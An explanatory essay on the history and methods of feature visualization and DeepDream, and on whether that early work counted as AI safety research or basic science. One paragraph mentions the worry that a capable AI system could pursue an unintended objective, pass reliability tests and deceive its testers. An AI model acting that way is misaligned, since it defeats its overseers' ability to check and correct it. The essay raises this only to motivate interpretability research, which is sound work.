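# Was early feature visualization AI safety research or basic science?

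## What feature visualization and DeepDream are

Feature visualization makes images that show what the parts of an artificial neural network respond to. A researcher picks one part of a trained network, and a computer gradually adjusts an image until that part responds strongly. The finished image is a clue to what the part does. DeepDream, which Google engineers released in 2015, uses the same method to exaggerate whatever a layer of the network detects in an image. It became famous for photographs in which clouds turn into birds and dogs. Both techniques belong to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks and why they give the outputs they do.

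### Neurons, layers and activations

Most of the early work dealt with image classifiers, which take in a picture and give a score to every category on a fixed list. GoogLeNet, a Google network also called InceptionV1, scores pictures against the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each picture enters the network as a list of about 150,000 numbers, with three colour values for each pixel in a 224 by 224 image.

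A neuron in such a network multiplies each of its inputs by a number, called the weight for that input, and adds up the products. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) notes that InceptionV1 then applies an operation called the ReLU, which turns any negative total into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. A layer is a group of neurons that take their inputs from the layer before and pass their activations to the layer after. InceptionV1 also applies the same weights at every position in the image, and researchers call a set of neurons that share weights in this way a channel.

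During training, a program sets the weights by running millions of labelled pictures through the network and gradually changing the weights until the scores match the labels. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) gives a rough account of a trained network with 10 to 30 layers. The first layer perhaps responds to edges or corners, the middle layers to shapes such as a door or a leaf, and the last few to whole buildings or trees.

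Each neuron in the final layer has a label because it gives the score for a category such as "banana". Neurons in the layers before it have no labels, and people can learn very little from reading their weights. Neuroscientists had faced a similar problem with brains. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces the idea of studying a neuron through the images that activate it to the 1950s, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a particular angle.

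One way to study a neuron in an artificial network is to run a large set of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the neuron most. But photographs contain many things at once, so a neuron that responds to a picture of a bird on a branch may be responding to the bird or to the branch. An image made from scratch is less ambiguous, because the procedure adds only what raises the neuron's activation.

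### Activation maximization

The optimization behind feature visualization has the name activation maximization, which Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave it. Write x for the image, a(x) for the activation that the image produces in the chosen neuron, and R(x) for a penalty on images of an unwanted kind. The task is then:

choose the image x that maximizes a(x) − R(x)

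The usual way to solve it is gradient ascent. The gradient has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which the quantity rises as that pixel gets brighter. The computer calculates the gradient, changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the quantity, and repeats. The network's weights stay fixed throughout, whereas training uses much the same calculation to change them.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a neuron has only two pixels as input, with weights 2 and −1, so that its activation is a(x) = 2x₁ − x₂. This leaves out the ReLU, as Alexander Mordvintsev, the Google engineer who created DeepDream, did in his 2016 notebook *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*, because a neuron stuck at zero gives no gradient to follow. Zero stands for average brightness, so negative values mean darker than average. The gradient is (2, −1) for every image. If we start at (0, 0) and take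 steps of 0.1 times the gradient, the first step leads to (0.2, −0.1), where the activation is 0.5.

Without a penalty, the pixels grow without limit. Subtracting a penalty of half the squared length of x, R(x) = ½(x₁² + x₂²), pulls each pixel toward zero in proportion to its size, so the direction of each step becomes (2 − x₁, −1 − x₂). At the point (2, −1) the step is zero, and the activation settles at 5.

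| Steps taken | Image, no penalty | Activation, no penalty | Image, with penalty | Activation, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.5 | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.5 |
| 10 | (2, −1) | 5 | (1.30, −0.65) | 3.26 |
| 100 | (20, −10) | 50 | (2.00, −1.00) | 5.00 |

The best image under the penalty is a copy of the neuron's weights, with the first pixel bright and the second dark. Erhan and colleagues made the same point about real networks. They fixed the image's length instead of penalizing it, which makes the best image for a first-layer neuron proportional to its weights.

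This shortcut doesn't work for deeper neurons. Their gradient changes as the image changes, and gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum. Erhan and colleagues tested for this by starting from nine different random images, and were surprised that most of them led to roughly the same pattern.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to the labelled neurons at the end of an ImageNet classifier. As in the two-pixel example, they started from an image of zeros and used a squared-length penalty. They maximized a category's raw score rather than the probability the network derives from it, because a procedure can raise the probability of "banana" just by lowering the other categories' scores.

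### Why real images need more constraints

Limiting the size of the numbers is not enough when there are 150,000 to adjust instead of two. Gradient ascent on a real network tends to produce high-frequency noise, a fine speckle in which the values jump sharply from one pixel to the next. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that strongly activates the "bell pepper" neuron and that the network classifies as a bell pepper, but in which a person sees only static.

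Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, connect these patterns with adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly so that a network mislabels them. They say they do not fully understand where the noise comes from, but part of the cause seems to be operations that shrink the image as it passes through the network by skipping or merging positions. Working backwards through those operations to find the gradient gives some pixels a larger share of it than their neighbours, which produces a checkerboard.

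Regularization means constraining the image to keep it away from such noise, and the penalty R(x) is one way to do this. A common choice is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so penalizes speckle heavily and smooth areas lightly. Other constraints are hard to express as a penalty. For example, the computer can blur the image slightly after every step, or randomly shift, rotate and rescale it before each step, which favours patterns that still activate the neuron after a small displacement. Nguyen and other colleagues went further in 2016 by training a second network to generate realistic pictures and searching only among the pictures it could produce.

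Each of these choices affects the resulting image. Blurring suppresses real edges along with the noise. A generator gives the most lifelike pictures, but it can be hard to tell which details come from the generator and which from the network under study. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert preferred lighter constraints. They applied random shifts, rotations and rescalings, and they adjusted the strengths of coarse and fine patterns across the whole picture, scaled to carry equal energy, instead of adjusting individual pixels. Each of their images took 2,560 steps.

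Even a clean picture can mislead, since it normally shows a single extreme case. One GoogLeNet neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and a single image may not show all three. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore generated several images at once, adding a term that rewarded differences between them, and compared the results with real photographs. Researchers still disagree about how common such mixed neurons are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, argued that people can now understand most neurons even in very large models.

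### How DeepDream differs

In feature visualization the researcher names the target, for example one neuron, one channel or the score for "banana". In DeepDream the researcher picks only a layer. The quantity to maximize is the sum of the squares of all the activations in that layer:

a₁(x)² + a₂(x)² + … + aₙ(x)²

Squaring the activations before summing them makes the gradient favour neurons that are already strongly active. If a photograph gives a layer's two neurons activations of 3 and 1, raising the stronger activation by 0.1 adds 0.61 to the sum of squares, while raising the weaker one by the same amount adds 0.21. Google's published code, the notebook *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, implements this in a single line that weights each neuron's share of the gradient by its current activation.

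The second difference is that feature visualization usually starts from random noise, while the DeepDream notebook starts from a photograph of the sky. If part of a cloud slightly activates neurons that respond to birds, the first step makes that part a little more birdlike. Those neurons then respond more strongly, and the next step makes it more birdlike still. Mordvintsev and colleagues described the instruction to the network as "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" Animals turned up so often because the network had trained mostly on pictures of animals.

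To make the images look better, the notebook shifts the picture at random before each step. It also works at four sizes, from small to large, taking ten steps at each and carrying the new details up to the next. The choice of layer changes the style, with lower layers giving strokes and textures and higher ones giving whole objects.

The starting image is the less important of the two differences because it can be swapped. Mordvintsev's TensorFlow notebook also optimizes a single channel starting from a photograph, and *Inceptionism* includes "dreams" that began as pure noise. The objective matters more because it limits DeepDream as a research tool. A DeepDream image mixes the effects of a whole layer, so a viewer who finds a bird in it cannot tell which neurons produced it. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) draws the same distinction between DeepDream,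 which showed only what is "interesting to the network", and its own later pictures, which showed what individual neurons do.

### People and dates

Four people recur in this history. Mordvintsev, a self-described "tinkerer, coder, researcher, and artist", wrote DeepDream while exploring neural networks, after an idea came to him on a sleepless night in May 2015. Chris Olah was a software engineering intern at Google that summer. He later led interpretability research at OpenAI and co-founded the online journal *Distill* and the AI company Anthropic. Mike Tyka, a Google engineer, had studied biochemistry and made sculptures of protein molecules before he took up neural networks, according to *Mike Tyka*, a profile by the San Francisco arts foundation Gray Area. Ludwig Schubert joined this work with the 2017 *Distill* article, for which he visualized every channel of GoogLeNet, and by 2020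 he was at OpenAI with Olah.

The main works appeared in this order:

- June 2009: Erhan and colleagues, at the Université de Montréal, introduced activation maximization and tried it on networks trained on handwritten digits and on small patches of natural images.
- December 2013: Simonyan and colleagues, at Oxford, used it on a network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs.
- 18 June 2015: Mordvintsev and colleagues published *Inceptionism* on Google's research blog.
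- June 2015: Jason Yosinski and colleagues published *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), with new regularizers and a free tool that displays a network's activations live from a webcam.
- 1 July 2015: Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka released their code in a second post, *DeepDream* (2015), which gave the technique its lasting name.
- 2016: Nguyen and colleagues introduced the generator method.
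- 7 November 2017: Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published *Feature Visualization* in *Distill*.
- 6 March 2018: Olah, Satyanarayan and five co-authors followed with the article *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), which combined feature visualization with methods for tracing a network's decisions. Google released Lucid, the team's visualization software, at the same time.
- 2019: Shan Carter, Schubert, Olah and others published *Activation Atlas*, which maps many of a network's features in one picture.
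- 10 March 2020: Olah and colleagues, by then at OpenAI, published *Zoom In* and turned from single neurons to the connections between them.

Interpretability research at Anthropic now has an explicit safety purpose. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a shift toward research that can help AI safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. AI safety research aims to reduce harm from AI systems that behave in ways their makers did not intend. The dispute is over whether that aim already guided the people who made the early pictures, or whether they were doing basic science and they and others attached a safety purpose to it later.

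## What separates basic science from safety research

Whether early feature visualization was basic science or safety research depends partly on what those labels mean. "Basic" describes how much researchers have a use in mind when they do the work, while "safety" describes one particular use, so a project can be both or neither.

### Basic and applied research

Many governments count their research spending with definitions from the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*. It defines basic research as work done primarily to gain new knowledge of the foundations of phenomena, "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but with "a specific, practical aim or objective". In computing, for example, the OECD counts research on the general properties of algorithms for large amounts of real-time data as basic, and research on how spammers operate, with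 the aim of reducing spam, as applied. A third category, experimental development, covers work on new or better products and processes.

The OECD also divides basic research into pure and oriented research. Researchers do pure basic research to advance knowledge, without seeking economic or social benefits. They do oriented basic research because they expect it to build a broad base of knowledge for solving a current or future problem. Research on energy-saving technologies can be oriented basic research when it has a clear direction but no specific use in view. Research on how neural networks work can also qualify if the researchers expect the knowledge to help prevent AI accidents one day.

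A project is classified mainly by the expected use of its results, so later events don't change its category. The OECD points out that people doing basic research may not know about potential applications at the time. If somebody finds an application ten years later, the original work is still basic research.

However, some projects fit more than one category. The search for a treatment during an epidemic, for example, may involve both basic and applied research. Other activities fit none, because the OECD counts only work that people plan and keep records of, so an evening of tinkering may not qualify, regardless of its results.

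### Bohr, Edison and Pasteur

In *Pasteur's Quadrant*, the political scientist Donald Stokes (1997) challenged the common view that research becomes less basic as it becomes more applied. He associated this view with Vannevar Bush, who led American government research during the Second World War and wrote in 1945 that scientists perform basic research without thought of practical ends.

Louis Pasteur was the main counterexample to the idea that research falls on a line from basic to applied, because he would belong at both ends. As Stokes explained in *Completing the Bush Model*, Pasteur wanted to understand disease at the most fundamental level so that he could deal with silkworms, anthrax in sheep and cattle, spoiled milk and wine, and rabies. Stokes therefore asked separately whether a piece of research was inspired by a quest for fundamental understanding and whether it was inspired by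 considerations of use.

| | No considerations of use | Considerations of use |
|---|---|---|
| Quest for fundamental understanding | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr) | Use-inspired basic research (Louis Pasteur) |
| No such quest | No name | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison) |

Bohr had no immediate use in mind when he looked for a model of the atom, but Edison was in a hurry to sell electric light. When Edison heated a filament in a vacuum, he saw an effect now named after him, wrote it in his notebook and carried on. Stokes repeats a historian's suggestion that Edison might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron if he had stopped to think about what he had seen.

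*Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant* (Klahr, 2019) quotes a passage in which Stokes assigns to the unnamed box research that comes from curiosity about particular things and aims at neither a general explanation nor a use. Stokes's example is the systematic work on markings and species behind a field guide to birds. A catalogue of what every channel in one neural network responds to could also belong there, if its makers had no wider theory or application in mind.

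Neural networks, unlike atoms, are engineered products, but studying them can still be basic science. Stokes describes a precedent in Irving Langmuir, who became fascinated by the surfaces of electronic components that General Electric manufactured, which no scientist had seen before the technology existed. Langmuir won a Nobel Prize for working out their physics, and his results were also the basis for valuable patents. Stokes expected more and more science to be about phenomena that people first meet in technology.

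Stokes saw both questions as matters of degree, and he didn't rank the boxes. Klahr complains that most papers he found on the subject treat Pasteur's box as the best one, and that some add arrows to the diagram pointing toward it. This preference gives researchers an incentive to describe their past work as more use-inspired than it was.

### Reliability, harm and advanced AI

Stokes's questions don't specify what the use is. For safety, the simplest proposal is in *What Is AI Safety?*, where the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Their definition includes work on bias, misinformation and privacy. They contrast it with what they call the Catastrophic Conception, which holds that AI safety is exclusively or mainly about catastrophes that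 future systems might cause. They think this narrower idea is as old as the phrase "AI safety".

Other definitions fall in between. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as the avoidance of unintended harmful outcomes and treats deliberate attacks as a matter of security. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential research agenda from 2016, concentrates on unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design. These definitions cover both a medical system that misreads scans and a future system that escapes its makers' control, but they leave out harms that people cause deliberately.

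Whether a paper counts as safety research can depend on the definition used. Suppose a team visualizes the neurons of a face-recognition system to find out whether it works worse for some ethnic groups. This is safety research under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition but not under the Catastrophic Conception. For the same reason, two people could agree on what happened in 2015 and still disagree about whether to call it safety research.

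Work that makes a system more reliable, meaning that it does its job more consistently, is not always safety research. If a phone app for sorting holiday photos labels sheep as dogs, a developer might visualize the network's neurons to find the fault. Fixing it would make the app more reliable but would hardly prevent any harm. The same kind of repair in a system that reads X-rays could prevent injuries, so it would count as safety research under the broad definition.

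Neither repair addresses the main worry about advanced AI, which is that a very capable system might pursue an objective its makers did not intend. Such a system could work well enough to pass every reliability test while pursuing the wrong objective. Harding and Kirk-Giannini report that many researchers doubt that watching a system's behaviour will be enough in such cases, partly because the system might deceive its testers. This doubt is one reason to study a system's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

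Basic science and safety research overlap a good deal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that methods for handling unfamiliar inputs or detecting anomalies can help estimate and improve the reliability of an AI system's components, and many people regard such methods as safety research. But a sentence about debugging in an old paper is weak evidence of concern about advanced AI, because almost everyone who builds a classifier cares about errors.

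Making a network easier to understand does not automatically count as safety work. A bank might explain to a customer why an algorithm rejected her loan application only because she has a right to know. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would not count such work as AI safety unless it aimed to reduce harm, however valuable the explanation was.

### Finding an idea and justifying it

In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach contrasted how a thinker finds a theorem with how he presents it to a public. He called these the context of discovery and the context of justification. Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, illustrates the usual reading with the theory of relativity. The details of Einstein's life belong to its discovery, and the arguments and evidence for it belong to its justification. The view that a new idea's merit does not depend on how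 somebody arrived at it had already become widely accepted in the 19th century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*.

It also helps to separate why someone made pictures of neurons from whether the pictures help make AI safer. A researcher's sincere wish to make AI safer doesn't show that the pictures help, and their usefulness is little evidence of why anyone made them.

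This stretches Reichenbach's distinction, which concerned the reasoning behind scientific claims rather than the reasons for doing a project. Philosophers also disagree about the original distinction. Aufrecht argues that it has no single, easily understood meaning, and that Reichenbach's own use differs from the modern one, which contrasts how people came to believe a claim with whether the claim is justified.

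Reichenbach's remarks about publication apply more directly. He observed that real thinking is vague and skips steps, and that scientists replace it with an orderly reconstruction when they publish. The introduction to a paper is often a reconstruction too. Its authors may write it after the experiments, for reviewers who want to know why the result matters, so it can omit their original reason for the work and include reasons they thought of afterward.

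### Four tests

There are at least four ways to decide whether a past piece of work was safety research:

- Motive: did the researchers do it because they wanted to reduce harm from AI?
- Stated purpose: did their publications say at the time that this was what the work was for?
- Venue and audience: did they present it where people working on AI safety would read it, or get money meant for safety?
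- Actual use: has anyone used it to make AI systems safer?

Researchers' motives are private and usually mixed. The Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy argued in 1940 that the main motives for research are curiosity, professional pride and ambition. He thought this was as true of physiologists as of mathematicians. A physiologist may be glad that his work helps people, but Hardy did not believe that this was his main motive. If Hardy was right, requiring safety research to be motivated mainly by safety would be too strict, because the equivalent requirement would disqualify much of medical research.

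A more practical test is whether the concern affected what the researcher did. Stokes reserved Pasteur's quadrant for work directly influenced by both aims, understanding and use. Pasteur's practical aims clearly influenced his work, since someone who only wanted to understand microbes would have had no special reason to begin with sick silkworms and sour wine.

A stated purpose is much easier to check, because publications have dates. But authors choose their words for an audience, so they may leave out a reason that reviewers would find odd or add one that funders like.

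Venue and audience matter because a field is also a community. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that the boundaries of a discipline affect what researchers read, who works with whom, and which people policymakers treat as experts. If nobody in AI safety knows about a paper, it can't contribute much to the field, whatever its authors intended. But this test is unfair to early work, since a young field has few journals, conferences and grants of its own.

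Actual use is a poor way to classify research, even though it is probably what matters most to someone who wants AI to be safe. Nobody can know at the start how research will turn out, and a failed trial of a cancer drug is still cancer research. Classifying by use would also mean that a discovery could become safety research decades after it was made, because someone else found a use for it.

### People, projects and fields

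A project's purpose is separate from the motives of the people who work on it. The OECD describes each project as having "its own objectives and expected outcomes". For example, an engineer may join a medical-imaging project for the salary, even though the project's purpose is to help patients.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini define the field by the aims of its projects, which leaves it somewhat unclear whose aim counts when the people involved want different things. One co-author might be worried about advanced AI, another might enjoy the pictures, and their employer might want better products or good publicity. One of them would then have done the work for the sake of safety, even though safety was not the purpose of the project.

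A field's purpose can also change. If most people who study the internals of neural networks come to do so to make AI safer, the field has acquired a safety purpose. But we can't infer from this why an earlier researcher wrote a particular paper.

### Three meanings of "added afterwards"

Suppose that a researcher published pictures of neurons in 2015 without mentioning safety, and that in 2020 she described them as a contribution to it. A critic might say that she added the purpose afterwards. This could mean any of the following:

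- She invented the motive. In 2015 she was not thinking about safety, and in 2020 she said or implied that she was.
- She disclosed an old motive. She was already worried about AI in 2015 but kept it out of her publications.
- She discovered a new use. She makes no claim about what she wanted in 2015, only that the pictures have turned out to help.

All three are retrospective justifications, because in each case she gives a safety reason that was missing from the original publication. Only the invented motive is a false account of the past, and even that may not be a lie, because people misremember their reasons, especially after years of working with colleagues who share a newer one.

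The wording of the later statement may not settle which of these happened, since "This work helps us make AI safe" is compatible with all three. To tell an old motive from an invented one, a historian needs evidence from the time, such as a letter, a recorded talk or a job the researcher took for that reason. To establish a new use, the historian only needs to show that somebody has used the work that way, regardless of what the researcher was thinking in 2015.

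### Three hard cases

The tests give conflicting answers in the cases below. For Hardy, they ask about cryptography instead of AI safety.

| Case | Motive | Stated purpose | Venue and audience | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy's number theory | No | No | No | Yes, for the field |
| A researcher who hides her worry about AI | Yes | No | No | Unknown |
| A researcher who adopts safety language for a grant | No | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

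Hardy was proud of number theory partly because it was remote from practical life. He wrote that no discovery of his had made, or was likely to make, any difference to the comfort of the world. He also thought it very unlikely that anyone would find a military use for number theory for many years. Coutinho notes in *Coda* that Hardy was a confirmed pacifist writing during the Second World War.

In August 1977 Martin Gardner described the RSA encryption method in *Scientific American*. The method relies on the fact that anyone can multiply two large primes on a computer, but recovering the primes from the product is far harder. Cook (2025) recalls in *Looking back at Martin Gardner's RSA article* that Ron Rivest, one of the method's inventors, estimated that factoring the product of two 63-digit primes would take about 40 quadrillion years.

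A small example shows how directly RSA uses number theory. The receiver picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, together with the exponent 3. To encrypt the number 4, a sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Because the receiver knows the primes, she can calculate (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. She then finds the number 7, which leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20. She raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets back the remainder 4. This works because of a theorem by Leonhard Euler, whom Hardy had listed among the great mathematicians whose work he considered almost wholly useless.

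Coutinho writes that modern cryptography "completely changed our views toward the applicability of number theory", but it did not change Hardy's reasons for studying the subject. His work was pure basic research by the OECD's definition, and cryptography is a clear case of a use that other people discovered later. People remember this case because it succeeded, so it can't show how often research without a practical purpose turns out to be useful.

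The second researcher in the table studies vision networks because she thinks advanced AI could be dangerous. Her papers discuss only how networks recognize shapes, perhaps because she expects reviewers to find the worry far-fetched. Stokes classified research by what inspires it, so he could put her work in Pasteur's box even though her readers would put it in Bohr's. If she explains herself five years later, she is disclosing an old motive, but her readers would still be right to ask for evidence from the time, since an invented explanation would sound the same.

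A curious colleague with no interest in safety might have run the same experiments as she did. Her motive would then explain why she was in the laboratory, but very little about what she did there. But choosing a subject is one of the most important decisions in research, and she might have spent those years on something else if she had not been worried about safety. It seems reasonable to call her work safety-motivated basic research, and to call her papers, taken alone, basic science.

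The researcher who wants a grant is in the reverse position. Harding and Kirk-Giannini mention that grantmaking bodies now fund AI safety, which gives people a reason to use its vocabulary. Suppose he only wants to know how networks work, but writes in his application that the results will help prevent accidents. If the funder chooses the project for its value to safety and holds him to that goal, the project has a safety purpose even though he doesn't share it. If he runs the same experiments he would have run anyway, "safety" describes his application better than his research. If he then says that the experiments he finished before the grant were also for safety, he is claiming a motive he didn't have.

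## How DeepDream began, and what part art played

When Alexander Mordvintsev made the first DeepDream images, studying neural networks was not his job. He had joined Google in 2014 and been assigned to a team in Zurich that worked on SafeSearch, which keeps spam and pornography out of search results. That work was meant to protect people using a search engine, not to stop AI systems from behaving in ways their makers did not intend.

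In *The Artist in the Machine*, the historian of science Arthur I. Miller (2019) writes that the assignment worried Mordvintsev, who thought of himself as "a computer vision guy". After talking to colleagues, he became obsessed with how image networks reason and why they work at all. Google let its engineers spend up to a fifth of their time on other projects related to the company, and he used his to find out.

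Mordvintsev had been experimenting for a while before the night that made him famous. Kate Vass Galerie, which sells his work, describes 1,000 early pictures in its profile *The Art and Science of Alexander Mordvintsev*. He made them with an older network called AlexNet, one for each of its categories, by adapting a method from a published paper. The gallery's announcement *Alexander Mordvintsev wins the Swiss AI Award 2025* (2025) shows an image dated April 2015 and titled "Just before DeepDream". He must have chosen that title later, because the name DeepDream did not appear until July.

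### Two accounts of one night

In Miller's version, Mordvintsev woke just after midnight on 18 May 2015, sure he had heard a noise, and while he was up, an idea for exploring a network layer by layer became clear enough to program. Researchers at Oxford had been reconstructing pictures from the activity inside a network to see what each layer kept of the original. Mordvintsev instead had the computer change the picture to strengthen whatever a middle layer had begun to detect.

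His test picture showed a cat and a beagle. He used only the part with the cat, and the result was a beast with two sets of eyes on its head, another set on its haunches, and dog features all over its body. He stayed up until 2 a.m. writing a report full of such images.

Mordvintsev told the story differently in an interview with the art blogger Jason Bailey, quoted in *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years* (Bailey, 2019). He said he woke from a nightmare and started work at 2 a.m. He wanted to try an idea he had had for quite a while, using a network for super-resolution, which sharpens a picture by adding plausible detail. The network did add details, he said, "but not the ones I expected".

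Even the date, 18 May 2015, is uncertain. Bailey's collection of the earliest DeepDream images includes one, *Custard Apple*, dated 16 May. Miller describes Google's headquarters in California as "in full swing" that night, but 18 May was a Monday, so 2 a.m. in Zurich was 5 p.m. on Sunday in California. The night may have been a day later, or colleagues may have seen the images at home. Mordvintsev treats 18 May as the anniversary and, according to the art marketplace Verse, marked the sixth by rendering a new image from the original starting picture and network.

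Discrepancies like these are normal in a story told years later. The difference over the original idea is more important, because trying to understand hidden layers is basic research, while trying to sharpen photographs has a practical aim. Both may be true, since Mordvintsev had been trying to understand networks for months, and super-resolution could have been the experiment he tried that night. The published code fits this reading because it enlarges the picture in stages and adds detail at each size, much as a program for sharpening photographs might. He was not trying to prevent harm from AI or to make art in either version.

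### How the images reached Olah

Mordvintsev posted several images on an internal Google site, assuming nobody would notice them for a while. They spread through the company within hours, and he later gave a talk about them.

Chris Olah heard the talk as an intern at Google Brain, a research group of about 30 people at the time. He was already spending most of his time trying to understand what happens inside neural networks, but his methods mostly failed. In the podcast interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree* (Wiblin and Olah, 2021), he remembered being so excited that "I dumped all the projects that I was doing and got involved." He spent hours visualizing different layers and varying the method.

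Olah also recalled finding that the technique could visualize individual categories. The Oxford researchers Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman had already published pictures of ImageNet categories in 2013, and Mordvintsev had made his own with AlexNet, so Olah may have meant that the new version of the method worked for categories too.

He describes that summer as mysterious and exciting. Elsewhere in the interview he said that he cares about understanding networks partly for safety reasons, but he was talking about his work in general and didn't connect this to his decision to join the DeepDream project. He also thought the team hadn't really understood what it had found. He compared DeepDream to a distorted piece of glass that someone looks through before the microscope has been invented, and said the team only later turned it into a tool for seeing clearly. If he is right, the researchers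 could hardly have had a detailed plan for using it to make AI safer.

### The purposes in the blog post

The public first saw the method's strange results a few days before Google explained them, when someone leaked an image of a many-eyed creature on Reddit. The explanation came in the post *Inceptionism* on 18 June. In it, Mordvintsev and colleagues gave or suggested these purposes:

- Understanding: they began from the point that people "understand surprisingly little of why certain models work and others don't".
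- Checking what a network has learned: a picture of its idea of a fork can show whether it has picked up the right features.
- Correcting faults: a picture can reveal a mistake in what the network learned, as it did with dumbbells.
- Comparing layers: the images give a rough sense of how abstract each layer's features are.
- Improving architecture: the last paragraph includes better network designs among the benefits, without an example.
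- Art: they wondered whether networks could become "a tool for artists".
- Creativity: they thought the images might even shed a little light on the roots of the creative process.

Most of the scientific purposes concern how networks work or how to build better ones. The last two, which end the post, are speculative. The post does not mention safety, harm or more capable future systems. This doesn't rule out private worry, because people are unlikely to admit such worries on a company blog. But anyone who calls DeepDream safety research has to rely on evidence from outside the post, or on a generous reading of its sentences about checking and correcting.

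On the day the post appeared, some readers connected it with the dangers of AI. The discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, opened with a comment by the Google researcher Vincent Vanhoucke. He called the work "the most fun we've had in the office in a while" and said his colleagues had turned some of the images into giant posters. He also argued that neural networks did not deserve their reputation as black boxes, because researchers could now ask a model what it "wants" to see.

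One reader objected that networks were still opaque in many ways, even if people could look at separate layers. He thought people who made such statements sounded unaware of the risks of not knowing exactly what a program does, and he warned that more advanced systems might arrive sooner than expected. Another reader dismissed this as fearmongering, and a third replied that there were "plenty of reasons to be concerned about AI".

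The link between opaque networks and the risks of advanced AI was familiar enough in June 2015 for strangers to make it in a comment thread. In this exchange, a critic of Google used the safety argument to say that the pictures did not explain enough, while Vanhoucke was defending neural networks as a technology.

### The dumbbells

The dumbbell example comes closest to a safety argument. Mordvintsev and colleagues explained that people hope a network will extract the essence of a thing from its training examples. A fork, for instance, needs a handle and two to four tines, but can be any colour or size. To check whether their network had learned the essence of a given object, they generated pictures of the network's representation of it.

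When they did this for "dumbbell", they got four pictures of dumbbells with parts of human arms attached. They joked that no picture of a dumbbell seemed complete without "a muscular weightlifter" to lift it. They suggested that the network might never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it, and concluded that visualization could help correct "these kinds of training mishaps".

The pictures are good evidence that arms raised the network's score for "dumbbell", but weaker evidence of a practical fault, because the network might still have recognized a dumbbell lying on the floor. Testing this would require showing the network dumbbells without arms, and arms without dumbbells. The post doesn't report either test, a search through the training photographs, or a repair, such as adding photographs of dumbbells on their own and training the network again.

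Later researchers ran similar tests on other objects. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus and colleagues (2022) collected images that show a misleading cue without the object itself, and found that four ImageNet classifiers still reported the object. The classifiers labeled graffiti "freight car" and a jet of water "fireboat". The collection covers 100 categories, including "dumbbell".

*SpurLens* (2025) used the same 100 categories to look for misleading cues in five models that handle both pictures and text. For dumbbells, the strongest cue it found was a yoga block in two of the models, and a kettlebell, a fitness tracker and floor tiles in the other three. Newer models therefore still make the type of mistake that Google noticed in 2015. The cue varies between models, so we may learn little about one network from a picture of another's mistake.

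A "training mishap" of this kind is a concern about reliability, because a program that overlooks a dumbbell doesn't hurt anyone, and the post doesn't mention any risk of harm. A similar mishap would be a safety concern in a medical network that had learned to recognize a particular hospital's label instead of the disease.

The problem with the dumbbells arguably also resembles the worry that a powerful AI system could pass its tests while pursuing the wrong objective. The trainers wanted the network to learn one thing, but their examples fit another equally well, and its scores might not have shown which one it had learned.

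But this argument is about what the example can illustrate, and someone has to supply the link to powerful systems. Mordvintsev and colleagues called the problem a mishap and presented visualization as a way to fix it, as engineers would with an ordinary bug. The dumbbell example shows that the researchers were interested in finding hidden faults from the start, but not that safety was the reason.

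### From a closing remark to an auction

Interest soon shifted to art. The first post had mentioned it only at the end, but when Mordvintsev and colleagues released their code on 1 July, they said they were answering questions "from programmers and artists alike". They still described the method as a tool for understanding networks, but said it "also generated some beautiful art". They invited people to post their own images with the tag #deepdream.

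KQED's *Inside the Profoundly Creepy Dreams of Google's Neural Net* reports that the original post had more than 2,300 comments, including "Should I be scared?", by the time the code came out or soon afterwards. Apps then let people without programming skills transform their own photographs.

The dogs in DeepDream's images probably helped make it famous as art. The network had been trained on ImageNet, which has about 120 categories for dog breeds because its makers, years earlier, had wanted to test whether networks could make fine distinctions. In *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies*, Hertzmann (2020) compares the dog images with ones from networks trained on cars or places, which he finds interesting but less powerful. He suggests that DeepDream might not have excited people in the same way if ImageNet's makers had concentrated on cars.

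Several artists went well beyond the apps. *Deepdream prototypes* (2015) describes how Gene Kogan made animations by repeatedly zooming into the output and switching between layers. Mario Klingemann told Bailey that he had to learn a good deal of programming before he could look for ways to escape the usual "PuppySlug" style. He trained a network on album covers, with skulls as one category, and it tended to turn any face into a skull. He also got unusual textures by switching off selected activations, which he called "neural lobotomy".

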